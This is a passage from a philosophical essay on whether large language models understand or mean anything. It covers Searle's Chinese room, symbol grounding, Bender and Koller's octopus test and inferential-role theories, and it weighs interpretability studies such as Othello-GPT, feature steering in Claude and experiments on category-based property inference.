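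He also holds that a model has no set of concepts, because its training does not supply one. People's brains do have one, he argues, citing neurons that respond to a particular person or thing however it is presented. But training could produce such states without supplying them in advance, and whether it has done so depends on the activations and can't be determined from P. If engineers in each community trained a model on their own community's texts, and the texts, vocabulary and starting weights were the same, the two models would end up identical. If either deference or Harman's longer roles can give a model's words reference, these two models are like Oscar and his twin, who use the same words and make the same inferences but refer to different things.

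## Whether a system that works only on symbols can understand

The words in a field guide refer to birds, but the guide understands nothing. So even if a language model's word "water" refers to water, the model might understand the word no better than a book does. The philosopher John Searle argued that no computer understands anything just by running a program, however well it answers questions, because a program consists only of rules for handling symbols.

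### The man in the room

Searle was responding to a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader can infer that he did not eat it, though this isn't in the story, and the program could give the same answer. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

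In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines doing a computer program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. People pass in more characters, and he looks up their shapes in the rule book to find which shapes to pass back. He never learns that the incoming papers contain a story about a hamburger and some questions, or that the papers he passes back answer those questions as well as a Chinese speaker would.

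The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows.

1. If running a certain program is enough for understanding Chinese, then any system that runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general argument.

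1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic, because they operate on symbols only by their shapes.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax is not enough for semantics.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The room supports the third premise of this argument, since it seems to contain all the syntax anyone could want and no semantics.

In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed Searle's Chinese room because a program that conversed so well was still science fiction. Language models now converse that well, though nobody could run one by hand. A model with 100 billion weights does roughly 100 billion multiplications per token, so a person doing one every second would need about 3,000 years to produce one token. Daniel Dennett thinks such slowness matters because a system that can't keep up with its surroundings is not intelligent. But Searle's argument is about understanding,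 and we would still understand our own languages if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster. The slowness may still make our intuitions about the room unreliable.

The most common response, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored characters and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. He adds that the reply would make understanding too common, since someone could also describe his stomach as processing information.

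Even if Searle memorizes the rules, a system inside him might understand things that he does not. Ned Block and David Cole compare this to a case of multiple personality. Suppose someone asks in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?" The answer will reflect memories and opinions that come from the program and its data, not from Searle. So if anyone understands the question, it is not Searle, and his failure to understand it is not evidence that nobody does. This argument seems right, but it gives us no reason to believe that something in the room does understand.

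According to the robot reply, Searle is right about the room, but a computer could understand Chinese if it controlled a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle notes that this concedes that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the characters he receives come from a camera and some of those he passes out move the legs. He does not know this and only has more shapes to look up. Jerry Fodor objected that even if a causal link to the world through a man with a rule book is the wrong kind, another causal link might be the right kind. Searle also judges whether the robot understands by what the man inside it knows, but a person can see even though the neurons in their visual cortex do not know that their signals come from an eye.

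### Whether a role is only syntax

A role theorist can accept that the man does not understand Chinese. She thinks understanding depends on whether a system has states with the right roles, and that these states belong to the running system, not to the man who carries out its steps. In the first argument, she therefore denies that Searle "runs the program" in the relevant sense. In the general argument, she rejects the third premise, at least as Searle uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a computer state that represents kiwis because of its connections to states for BIRD and FLIGHTLESS, and perhaps to images of typical kiwis. If such connections can give a state its content, then handling symbols in the right pattern can be enough for semantics. The pattern must be internal to the system, however, so a rule book that only listed a reply to every possible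 conversation, like a lookup table that Block imagined, would not qualify even if it gave the right answers.

Searle argues that a network of inferences between symbols is still only syntax. The rules connect symbols by their shapes, so the man in his Chinese room who follows them learns only that "squiggle-squiggle" comes before "squoggle-squoggle". More rules would teach him longer sequences of shapes. Searle holds that the symbols have meaning only for the programmers and users who interpret them.

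This answer relies on an ambiguity in "program". A written program is purely formal, but a machine running it is a physical system in which some voltages cause others. David Chalmers parodies the argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic and syntax is not enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe is not enough to make a crumbly cake. A role theorist can agree that syntax alone has no content but deny that a running program is only syntax.

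Searle later objected that computation itself depends on interpretation, because some pattern among the molecules in a wall matches the structure of a word-processing program. Block and Chalmers replied that this match is accidental, because a computer would have gone into a different, suitable state if the user had pressed another key, and nothing similar is true of the wall. Inferential roles are dispositions, so they include facts about what a system would have done if its input had been different.

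Searle has a stronger argument if he means that nothing in the room connects its symbols to hamburgers. Putnam's reshuffling argument leads to the same conclusion, since a thinker's inferences are compatible with many assignments of reference. A two-factor theorist can therefore agree that an isolated system lacks one part of ordinary content without agreeing that it has no content.

### The dictionary and the octopus

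In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines its symbols only by other symbols to a person who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. She looks up one string of characters, finds another, looks that up, and never gets beyond the characters. Harnad called this the symbol-grounding problem, as van Duijn and colleagues explain. He thought symbols must at some point connect to something outside the language, such as perception.

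The method of Ramsey and Lewis can define force and mass together, so circular definitions are not in themselves a problem. An adult learner can also begin to interpret the dictionary by looking for a pattern that matches the concepts she already has. Piantadosi and Hill mention work from 2017 by Guillaume Lample and colleagues, who aligned the patterns among words in different languages and translated between them without any list of matching words. But this doesn't help someone learning a first language, who has no other set of symbols to match. The role theorist must say that such a learner acquires the concepts, or at least their internal part, by acquiring the network. Even then, Lewis's method needs some old terms that already refer to something, so Harnad's demand for a connection with the world remains.

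Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this demand to language models in 2020. In their "octopus test", two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and then impersonates one of the islanders. It does well at small talk but fails when the other islander asks for help defending against a bear. In a second failure, described by Piantadosi and Hill, the octopus's skill with the word "coconut" would not help it decide which object was a coconut. Knowing that coconuts are "brown" would not help either, because the octopus does not know which things "brown" refers to.

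Whether the octopus can help with the bear depends on what the islanders happened to write about. Current models have learned from a great deal of writing about bears and can give sensible advice. No amount of text, however, would let the octopus connect the word "coconut" with one of the objects in front of it. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. Their conclusion needs a premise like this, because failing to recognize a thing is not the same as failing to understand its name. In any case, a model trained on images as well as text could pick out the coconut.

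### Postage stamps

Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus test assumes that reference determines meaning. They point out that people can reason about the king of San Francisco, though there isn't one, and that a treaty stays in force if someone destroys the paper. Their main example is "postage stamp". A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or too small to see, or bigger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use scents. Nobody who knows the term has considered all these possibilities, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that reference can't determine the concept. The cases share a role, which is roughly that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. The role also changes as related concepts change. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps.

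The example refutes the view that a concept consists of the instances someone has met or imagined. It does not show that POSTAGE STAMP has no fixed reference, since the concept could refer to everything that fills the role, including stamps nobody has thought of. The example also relies on "payment" and "letter" already having meaning, so it does not show that a network could have meaning if none of its symbols referred to anything.

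Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others, as colour does. On this view, the octopus has part of the role of COCONUT but lacks the part that concerns how coconuts look. They compare the octopus to people who did not know that water is H2O. When chemists discovered this, the concept WATER became richer, but it already had meaning. The comparison is imperfect because those people had been drinking water all their lives, while the octopus has had no contact with coconuts.

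If meaning depends on relations among internal states, researchers have to examine those relations to find out what a model means. They can't infer it from the model's architecture, its training data or the fact that it learned by predicting text. Piantadosi and Hill give some reasons to expect the right relations. Human conceptual roles generated the text, so the text contains clues to them, much as the moon's movements contain clues to gravity. In 1980 Norman Packard and colleagues showed that the geometry of a system with several dimensions can sometimes be reconstructed from measurements along only one. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained without zinc ions but often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. Given these cases, it would be unwise to rule out in advance what a learner can get from text. Piantadosi and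 Hill say that whether a particular model has recovered human conceptual roles is an empirical question.

### Output without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's output is meaningless because the model lacks suitable intentions. They answer Piantadosi and Hill with the example of "and". They grant for the sake of argument that the word's introduction and elimination rules give its meaning, and that a model conforms to them. But an electrical circuit called an AND gate has the same structure, since its output is on exactly when both its inputs are on, and the gate does not mean "and". The pattern amounts to conjunction only if it relates propositions, and in their view a model's outputs do not express propositions.

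A role theorist can agree about the gate, since Church encoding has much the same limitation. But she does not have to define "and" before finding propositions for it to join. The sentences that a model joins with "and" have roles of their own, unlike the inputs to a lone gate. The gate therefore shows that one small pattern is not enough for meaning, which most role theorists already believed.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only modest intentions. A speaker need not think explicitly about conventions or her audience's beliefs. She implicitly intends to say that there is a bat in the window if her thought that there is one explains why she says so. Piantadosi and Hill think models meet a similar condition, because internal states with conceptual roles cause their output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model encodes "bat" with the same list of numbers whether the word refers to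 an animal or sports equipment. This is true of the numbers that enter the first layer, but later layers adjust them to fit the surrounding text. They also point out that the choice of each token is partly random. But developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would hardly accept that this makes the output meaningful.

There is also some evidence that models plan. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for possible rhyme words became active before the model wrote the second line of a couplet. When the researchers suppressed the planned word, the line changed. Such a state represents something the model has yet to write and helps explain what it writes, though it falls short of an intention to communicate. If such states have content, models may have the modest kind of intention. So arguing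 that models' states lack content because models lack intentions assumes much of what is in dispute.

### Roles grounded in perception and practice

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that models may reproduce the relations among human concepts. They deny that these relations amount to human meaning, because the roles of human concepts are grounded in perception, action and social practice. Someone who understands "grasp" knows what it is like to close her fingers around an object, and someone who asserts that snow is white must defend the claim if challenged. A model learns only that people say Paris is the capital of France. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models exploit the grounding people have supplied, and so circumvent Harnad's symbol grounding problem instead of solving it.

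They present this view in category theory, a branch of mathematics that represents processes as arrows. In a simplified form, two routes lead from a person's situation to propositions about the world:

situation → human-written text → propositions

situation → tokens → trained model → output → propositions

A hallucination is a proposition that the second route yields and the first does not, such as that photosynthesis needs soil. This definition is useful, but it does not help show that models lack understanding. The last arrow in the second route is defined as the user's interpretation of the output, and only people have a further arrow for experience of the world. The diagram therefore illustrates the conclusion that models do not interpret anything, but does not support it.

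A follower of Harman can accept much of what Floridi and colleagues claim about people. If roles extend into perception and action, a model trained only on text has at most part of the human role of GRASP, but that part could still be meaning. Floridi and colleagues also allow that a person can learn about Paris by reading. If she can do this only because she has perceived other things, their requirement resembles Chalmers's requirement that a first tier of concepts get its reference from something other than inference. That would count against a model with no such tier, but it doesn't settle how large the tier must be or what could supply it.

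Floridi and colleagues doubt that sensors would be enough for a robot to understand, partly because the robot would only process digital representations of sensor data. But the brain also receives signals rather than the objects themselves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued against Searle that the brain works by changing the concentrations of chemicals that are meaningless in themselves. Without some account of why nerve signals are different, the objection would rule out human understanding too. The demand that speakers answer for their claims is harder to meet by adding sensors, because a camera does not make anyone accountable. But that demand comes from Brandom, and a theorist like Block, who defines roles by causes and effects, need not accept it.

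### Whether the processing is of the right kind

Freire and colleagues doubt that role theories apply to models, because they think the inferential patterns in a model do not resemble the processing these theories describe. They add that inferential roles in humans involve representations of the world that exist before language, which models clearly lack.

Most role theories specify which states lead to which, but leave open whether neurons or the layers of a network carry out the transitions. Neither the firing of a neuron nor the multiplication of long lists of numbers looks much like inferring that a robin is a bird. The objection has more force if inference requires rules that respond to logical form, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum believe, because a model might lack such rules. Likewise, the point about representations that precede language counts against a theory that includes perception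 in every role, but not against one that lets some concepts get their content from their connections to other concepts.

Still, a role theorist cannot conclude from good answers alone that a model understands, since different internal arrangements could produce the same answers. Freire and colleagues cite evidence that models develop structured representations of what they process, but interventions are needed to show whether a model uses those representations.

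### Does understanding require consciousness?

Searle later restated his conclusion to cover consciousness as well as understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to have held that a state can be about something in its own right only if it is at least potentially conscious. On that view, a model with no capacity for consciousness would understand nothing, however good its inferences were. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Freire and colleagues cite, about 82 per cent rejected or leaned against the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious, and about 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median chance of 1 per cent that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, and 25 per cent that they would exist by 2034.

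The view is attractive because hearing a sentence in a language we understand feels different from hearing noise. But a person can have the ability to answer a question without the matching feeling. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone asks a man for the sum of 5 and 7. He answers 12, but he consciously experiences hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. He seems to have understood the question he answered, whatever it felt like. According to Dennett, Searle confused having meaning with being conscious of having it.

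A role account can explain one kind of consciousness. Block calls information "access conscious" when it is available for reasoning and the control of action, which depends on what a state can cause. He distinguishes this from phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like to be in a state, which an inferential role does not obviously explain. Suppose a "zombie" behaves and makes inferences just as we do but has no experience. The role theorist will say that it understands "bird" as well as we do. Someone who thinks understanding is partly an experience will disagree, and no further fact about the zombie's inferences could settle the matter. The role theorist can reply that the zombie's teachers could not detect the difference and natural selection could not act on it, so experience would add nothing to the explanation of how people use words. This is a good reason for a science of language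 to leave experience out, but it does not refute someone who cares about understanding for other reasons.

Chalmers argues that any system with the right organization would have experiences. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job, it is hard to believe that her experience would disappear along the way. Even if he is right, this does little to show that language models are conscious. The chips preserve the role of every neuron, while a model could share our inferences about birds without being organized anything like a brain.

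Asking a model whether it understands doesn't help much. In 2024, ChatGPT first said that it understood English words, then said that it lacked genuine comprehension when the questions turned to Searle.

### Degrees of understanding

Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. But he said of a computer's understanding that "it is zero." Piantadosi and Hill's account explains how a concept that already has some meaning acquires more, so it does not directly answer him. They first need the claim that internal relations can give a state some meaning. If such relations can, Searle's conclusion does not follow from what the man in the Chinese room fails to understand, and it makes sense to ask how much a system understands.

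Experts are divided when asked for a yes or no answer. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Van Duijn and colleagues reject both the label "full understander" and the label "stochastic parrot", Bender and colleagues' term for a system that strings words together without reference to meaning. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder compares chatbots' understanding to people's understanding of quantum mechanics. People can use the equations to make predictions without deeply understanding why the equations are as they are.

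If a concept is an inferential role, partial understanding of it may not fall on a single scale. A two-year-old might pick a coconut out of a fruit bowl without knowing that it grew on a tree. A model trained only on text can explain how coconuts grow and why they float, but it cannot pick one out. Each has a part of the role that the other lacks, so it would be arbitrary to say that only one of them has begun to understand "coconut".

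## Evidence from inside language models

A machine could talk sensibly about birds for an hour without having any internal state that plays the role of BIRD. Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to show that good answers are not enough for intelligence. Two people can type only finitely many conversations in an hour, and Block imagines a large team listing all those in which the second party's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three lines typed so far and prints the fourth line of one of them.

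Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. Block allows that Martians with minds very different from ours could be intelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing sensible replies do not count as intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

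Whether or not the machine is intelligent, it lacks states with the inferential roles that matter to a role theorist like Block. Suppose it would say in one conversation that robins are birds and in another that robins lay eggs. If a technician changed the first reply to say that robins are fish, the second would not change. No single state affects both replies, so nothing in the machine has the inferential role of ROBIN or BIRD. A role theorist can discover this only by looking inside, because the machine gives the same answers as a person with those concepts would.

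No language model could store Block's whole list. Even if the questioner could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each of ten turns, the list would need 10³⁰ branches, while a model with a trillion weights has only 10¹² numbers. A model might still rely on a much smaller table. Yetman points out that a table has no answer for a case it doesn't contain. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give 13 × 12. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on move lists from the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the possible games. When they tested it on games of every kind, including the kind left out of training, it still chose legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time.

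A defender of the table could say that the matching is approximate. For example, a translation program might group words by the letter pairs they contain, and so translate "kitty" into French the same way as "kitten". Yetman answers that these groups would themselves be representations. They might be, but they would represent how words are spelled rather than represent cats.

### What makes an internal state a representation

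Good behaviour in new cases does not settle the matter either. Yetman imagines a driver who collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or turned right at each junction because she finds right turns easier. Yetman therefore proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something, such as birds:

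1. The state carries information about birds.
2. The system can use that information.
3. Using it enables the system to behave robustly where birds are concerned, which means that small changes in the circumstances don't upset the behaviour.
4. The state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

"Information" has its technical sense here. The information that a state R carries about a feature z is the amount by which R reduces uncertainty about z:

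I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. If half of a set of texts are about birds, the uncertainty about whether a given text is about birds is 1 bit. If R is active for 90 per cent of the bird texts and 10 per cent of the others, R leaves an uncertainty of about 0.47 bits, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information.

The first condition is easy to meet. A street map of Toronto carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it does not represent ink to a driver who uses it, because nothing she does involving ink depends on the map. The third and fourth conditions exclude such cases.

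Williams also requires structural correspondences to explain success, and Nicholas Shea holds that correct representation explains successful behaviour and incorrect representation explains failure. Harding (2023) adds that the state must be able to misrepresent. Yetman rejects both requirements, because a driver who always reads her map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, yet she still has a map. This example shows that a representation need not lead to success for every user. But it is hard to say what makes her map a map of Toronto without mentioning how people use such maps successfully. A concept must also allow for mistakes, so someone looking for concepts in a model has reason to keep Harding's condition.

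Yetman deliberately leaves open what a model's states represent. A state could meet all four conditions and still represent how people use the word "bird" rather than birds themselves.

### Finding a feature and changing it

A layer of a language model seems to hold more features than it has neurons, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. One way to separate them is with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of a layer from a small selection of directions. In a simplified form, it approximates the activations x as

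x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a direction and each f is a strength of zero or more. Training reduces the error in the approximation and also penalises large strengths, so most of them end up at or near zero for any one text. The researchers then look at the texts that make a given strength high. If these texts all concern birds, they have a candidate for a bird feature.

Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict whether a text is about birds. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the probe predicts "bird" whenever its score, the first activation minus the second minus 1, is positive. For activations of 3 and 1, the score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the probe predicts "bird". Before the model continues, an intervention could lower the first activation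 by 1 and raise the second by 1. Both activations would then be 2, and the score would be −1.

The intervention is necessary because a probe can succeed by detecting something other than the concept. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using LLaMA's activations. The probes did well at first, but some did worse than chance on negated versions of the statements. They had probably learned something that correlated with truth in the original examples. A bird probe might similarly detect feathers or talk of flying. Sparse autoencoders also have faults. For example, one group obtained interpretable features from networks with random weights.

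An intervention that doesn't change a network's answer is less informative than one that does. Networks often have several mechanisms that can produce the same answer, so disabling one may have no effect on the answer even if that mechanism normally contributes to it.

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found the best-known early feature, a direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model's output returned to the bridge on every subject and even identified the model as the bridge. This established that the feature could affect the output, but the setting was too extreme to reveal much about what the feature does in ordinary use.

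*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and answered "Austin". Inside the model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

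The swap shows that the Texas features affected the answer, because the sentence still mentioned Dallas and only the internal state had changed. A correlation between the features and mentions of Dallas would not have shown this, since a by-product with no effect on the answer would also correlate. The new features combined with the rest of the sentence as the old ones had, and the model named California's capital. A general push towards Californian subjects might have produced "Los Angeles" or "Hollywood" instead. This is evidence that the state has an inferential role, since it made a particular difference to what followed from the question.

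However, this result is evidence of only a small part of a role. If the features have the role of TEXAS, changing them should also change the model's answers about the state's neighbours, its largest city and whether it has a coast. A learned association linking California and "capital" to Sacramento could also explain the result, so we can't tell from it whether the model inferred the answer. And because Texas is a single place, the experiment does not test whether any internal state of the model represents a kind of thing.

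### Shallow and deep mechanisms in one model

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding and place such features at the lowest, conceptual understanding. At the second tier, a model understands the state of the world. It connects features in ways that match the facts and updates those connections when the facts change. At the third, it has principled understanding, because it has replaced a collection of memorised facts with a procedure that generates them.

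Their main example of the second tier is Othello-GPT. A single move in Othello can flip many discs, so the list of moves does not directly show who holds a square. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that they could read nearly the whole board from the model's activations with simple probes, if they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When they changed the activations to flip a disc, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board. The model therefore represents the position by Yetman's conditions. Here the representation also explains the model's success, because the model finds legal moves by keeping track of the board.

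For the third tier, Beckmann and Queloz use a tiny network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a loop of 113. On this loop 55 + 71 is 13, because the ordinary sum, 126, is 13 more than 113. At first the network only memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to answer almost every unseen sum correctly. It had learned to treat each number as a rotation, with 113 steps to a full circle, and to combine the rotations. Rotating by 55 steps and then by 71 ends at step 13, so the network needs no separate rule for subtracting 113. Nanda and colleagues tested the network at different stages of training, first with this mechanism disabled and then with everything else disabled. They found that the mechanism gradually took over from the memorised answers.

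Larger models seldom rely on one mechanism. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism that estimates the sum at roughly 92 and others that work out the last digit, and together they give 95. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the word "sport" raises the probability of every sport, and the name separately raises the probability of basketball. Even Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, when almost any empty square is a legal move. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

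The mixture can interfere with good reasoning. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that responds to the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to its subject matter can overwhelm it. The models are more likely to accept a valid argument about apples, edible fruits and fruits than one of a similar form about apples, "vegetations" and institutions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count a transition as an error when another system interferes with a rule, so on their view the models would have the rule but fail to apply it.

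Merullo and colleagues (2025) partly separated the mechanisms a model uses for recall from those it uses for reasoning. They removed components whose weights could change a lot with little effect on the model's average performance. The model then became worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but it could still largely reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given. So knowing that robins are birds and using that fact in an argument may depend on rather different parts of a model.

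Beckmann and Queloz conclude that success across many tasks cannot show which mechanisms produced it, and that even a model with a good mechanism may deserve less trust than a person who relies on a few principles. This is a reasonable worry about reliability, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that a model has a concept. A person, too, may remember that a robin has wings and work out that a newly discovered bird has them, and both transitions belong to the inferential role of her concept BIRD.

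### From dogs to corgis

Property inheritance is a more direct test of whether a model uses categories as kinds. If all dogs have some property, then corgis have it, however unusual corgis may be. People do not always follow this rule. In 1998 the psychologist Steven Sloman found that they extended a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds. He suggested that people might compare how similar the categories are instead of consulting a stored hierarchy.

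Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested which of these explanations fits language models. A typical question was whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. Because "daxable" is a made-up word, the answer cannot have been in a model's training data. They formed 2,016 pairs from 44 broad categories, such as birds and garden tools, and 1,281 narrower ones, so that the narrower category in each pair belonged to the broad one. They added an equal number of pairs in which it did not. Half of these added pairs used the nonmembers most similar to the broad category, and half used the least similar.

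They measured similarity in two ways. One measure came from how people use the words in text, with separate entries for different senses of a word. The other came from experiments in which people saw three things and picked the odd one out. The researchers tested four models with between 2 and 9 billion weights, which are small by current standards, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

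relative probability of "Yes" = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

A model answered correctly if this value was above 0.5 for a member of the category and below 0.5 for a non-member. The proportion of correct answers, which the researchers call taxonomic sensitivity, ranged from 0.79 to 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It hardly changed when they replaced "are daxable" with "have feps" in half of the questions. When the two halves of a question mentioned different properties, the models preferred "No" in 83 to 98 per cent of cases, so they were not just answering "Yes" whenever the categories matched.

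The relative probability of "Yes" also correlated with similarity, at 0.26 to 0.42 for the text-based measure and 0.59 to 0.68 for the measure based on people's judgements. The results for one category in the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, illustrate both effects.

| If garden tools are daxable, is this? | Member of the category | Similarity to garden tools | Relative probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
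| shovel | yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| hose | yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| spear | no | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| ham | no | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The model was more willing to extend a property to the hose than to the spear, although the text-based measure puts the spear closer to garden tools. For sea animals, it was more willing to extend a property to coral than to an aquarium, although the same measure puts the aquarium closer. Category membership alone doesn't explain the results either, because the model distinguished the hose from the shovel, which are both garden tools, and the spear from the ham, which are not. This is good evidence that models use more than the similarities measured in the study. But a model may have its own measure of similarity, on which hoses are closer to garden tools than spears are, and the study did not test for one.

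### Changing whether one thing is a kind of another

Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for an internal state that determines the answer. They hypothesized that a model works out whether the second category is a kind of the first, and that some set of directions in its activations encodes the result. They searched for these directions using distributed alignment search, which learns them by swapping activations along candidate directions between pairs of questions.

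Suppose a model is told that birds are daxable and answers "No" when asked whether orchids are. The researchers run the model separately on the same question about robins, then copy the activations along the learned directions from the robin run into the orchid run, leaving everything else unchanged. If those directions encode the judgement that one thing is a kind of the other, the model should now answer "Yes" about orchids.

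At the best layer and word, the answers matched this prediction in 80 to 90 per cent of exchanges. The exchanges usually worked best around the end of the second category's name, about a third of the way through the network or somewhat later. A method that learns directions might create an effect that was not there before, so the researchers also tried to make it link the same judgement to two irrelevant words, "chart" and "view". It always did worse with these.

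They then tried the learned directions on harder questions, which involved only dissimilar members and similar outsiders. The table gives the proportion of exchanges that produced the predicted answer.

| Model | Text-based similarity: all pairs | Text-based similarity: harder pairs | Human-based similarity: all pairs | Human-based similarity: harder pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
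| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The drop on the harder pairs suggests that the directions encode similarity as well as category membership, and Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the two are entangled in the models. The models also do worse on these pairs without the intervention, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, the result does not fit a model that first determines whether corgis are dogs and then applies the same rule to every dog.

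Inheritance should also have a direction, since robins being daxable does not imply that birds are. When the researchers reversed the questions about members, the models changed from "Yes" to "No" in only 24 to 49 per cent of cases. People also generalise from robins to birds, though less confidently, and a model forced to choose one word cannot express caution, so this failure may be less serious than it looks. The internal evidence is more favourable for two of the models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. When the researchers intervened at the end of the second category's name in these models, an exchange that had produced "Yes" in the proper direction did so for at most 16 per cent of reversed questions. For the smallest model the figure was over 70 per cent, although a differently worded prompt made that model much more sensitive to direction.

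The intervention meets Yetman's causal condition better than a probe could, because it changes the model's inferences about an unfamiliar property. However, it targets the general relation of being a kind of something, using the same directions for birds, tools and desserts. The study therefore provides evidence that models treat some things as members of kinds, but it does not identify a state that stands for dogs. Similarity also influences the models' inferences. This does not count against such a state unless people lack concepts of kinds too, since their inferences are also graded by similarity. Hume even held that resemblance determines which ideas a general word can recall.

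### An invented taxonomy

Dogs and corgis appear in so many texts that nobody can say exactly what taught a model to connect them. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by inventing both the things and their properties. It studies a related inference, from one member of a category to another. For example, people who learn that robins have a certain kind of bone will expect it more in sparrows than in whales.

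The researchers made up eight things with names such as "bisder" and "ruper" and sorted them into nested categories. One category contains all eight things. It divides into two large categories, and each of those divides into two small categories of two things each. Every category has two properties that all its members share. Two things in the same small category therefore have six of these properties in common, two things in the same large category but different small ones have four, and any other pair has two. The training sentences never referred to the categories and only attached properties to things, as in "bisder gruffles deakly".

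The researchers mixed these sentences into further training of two families of models, Pythia and OLMo 2, alongside ordinary text. The invented sentences made up about 2 to 4 per cent of the training text for 5,000 steps. One extra property, P, appeared only with one thing and never with its closest relative, the target. Each of the six more distant things had an extra property of its own, C₁ to C₆. After training, the researchers compared how strongly the model expected the target to have P and how strongly it expected the target to have the others. For one form of sentence, the induction advantage is

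log p(P | target) − average of log p(Cᵢ | target).

The researchers averaged this advantage over twelve sentence forms, ten of which had not appeared in training. If a model gave P a probability of 0.02 and each of the others 0.005, the advantage would be log 4, or about 1.4 with natural logarithms. An advantage of zero would mean that the model gave no extra probability to the property of the target's closest relative.

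The models did develop an advantage. They gave the highest probability to facts they had read, a lower one to P for the target, and the lowest to the properties of distant things. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from training. This shows that the models grouped bisder with ruper because of what the two had in common, and were not responding only to the sound of the invented names or to the extra sentences.

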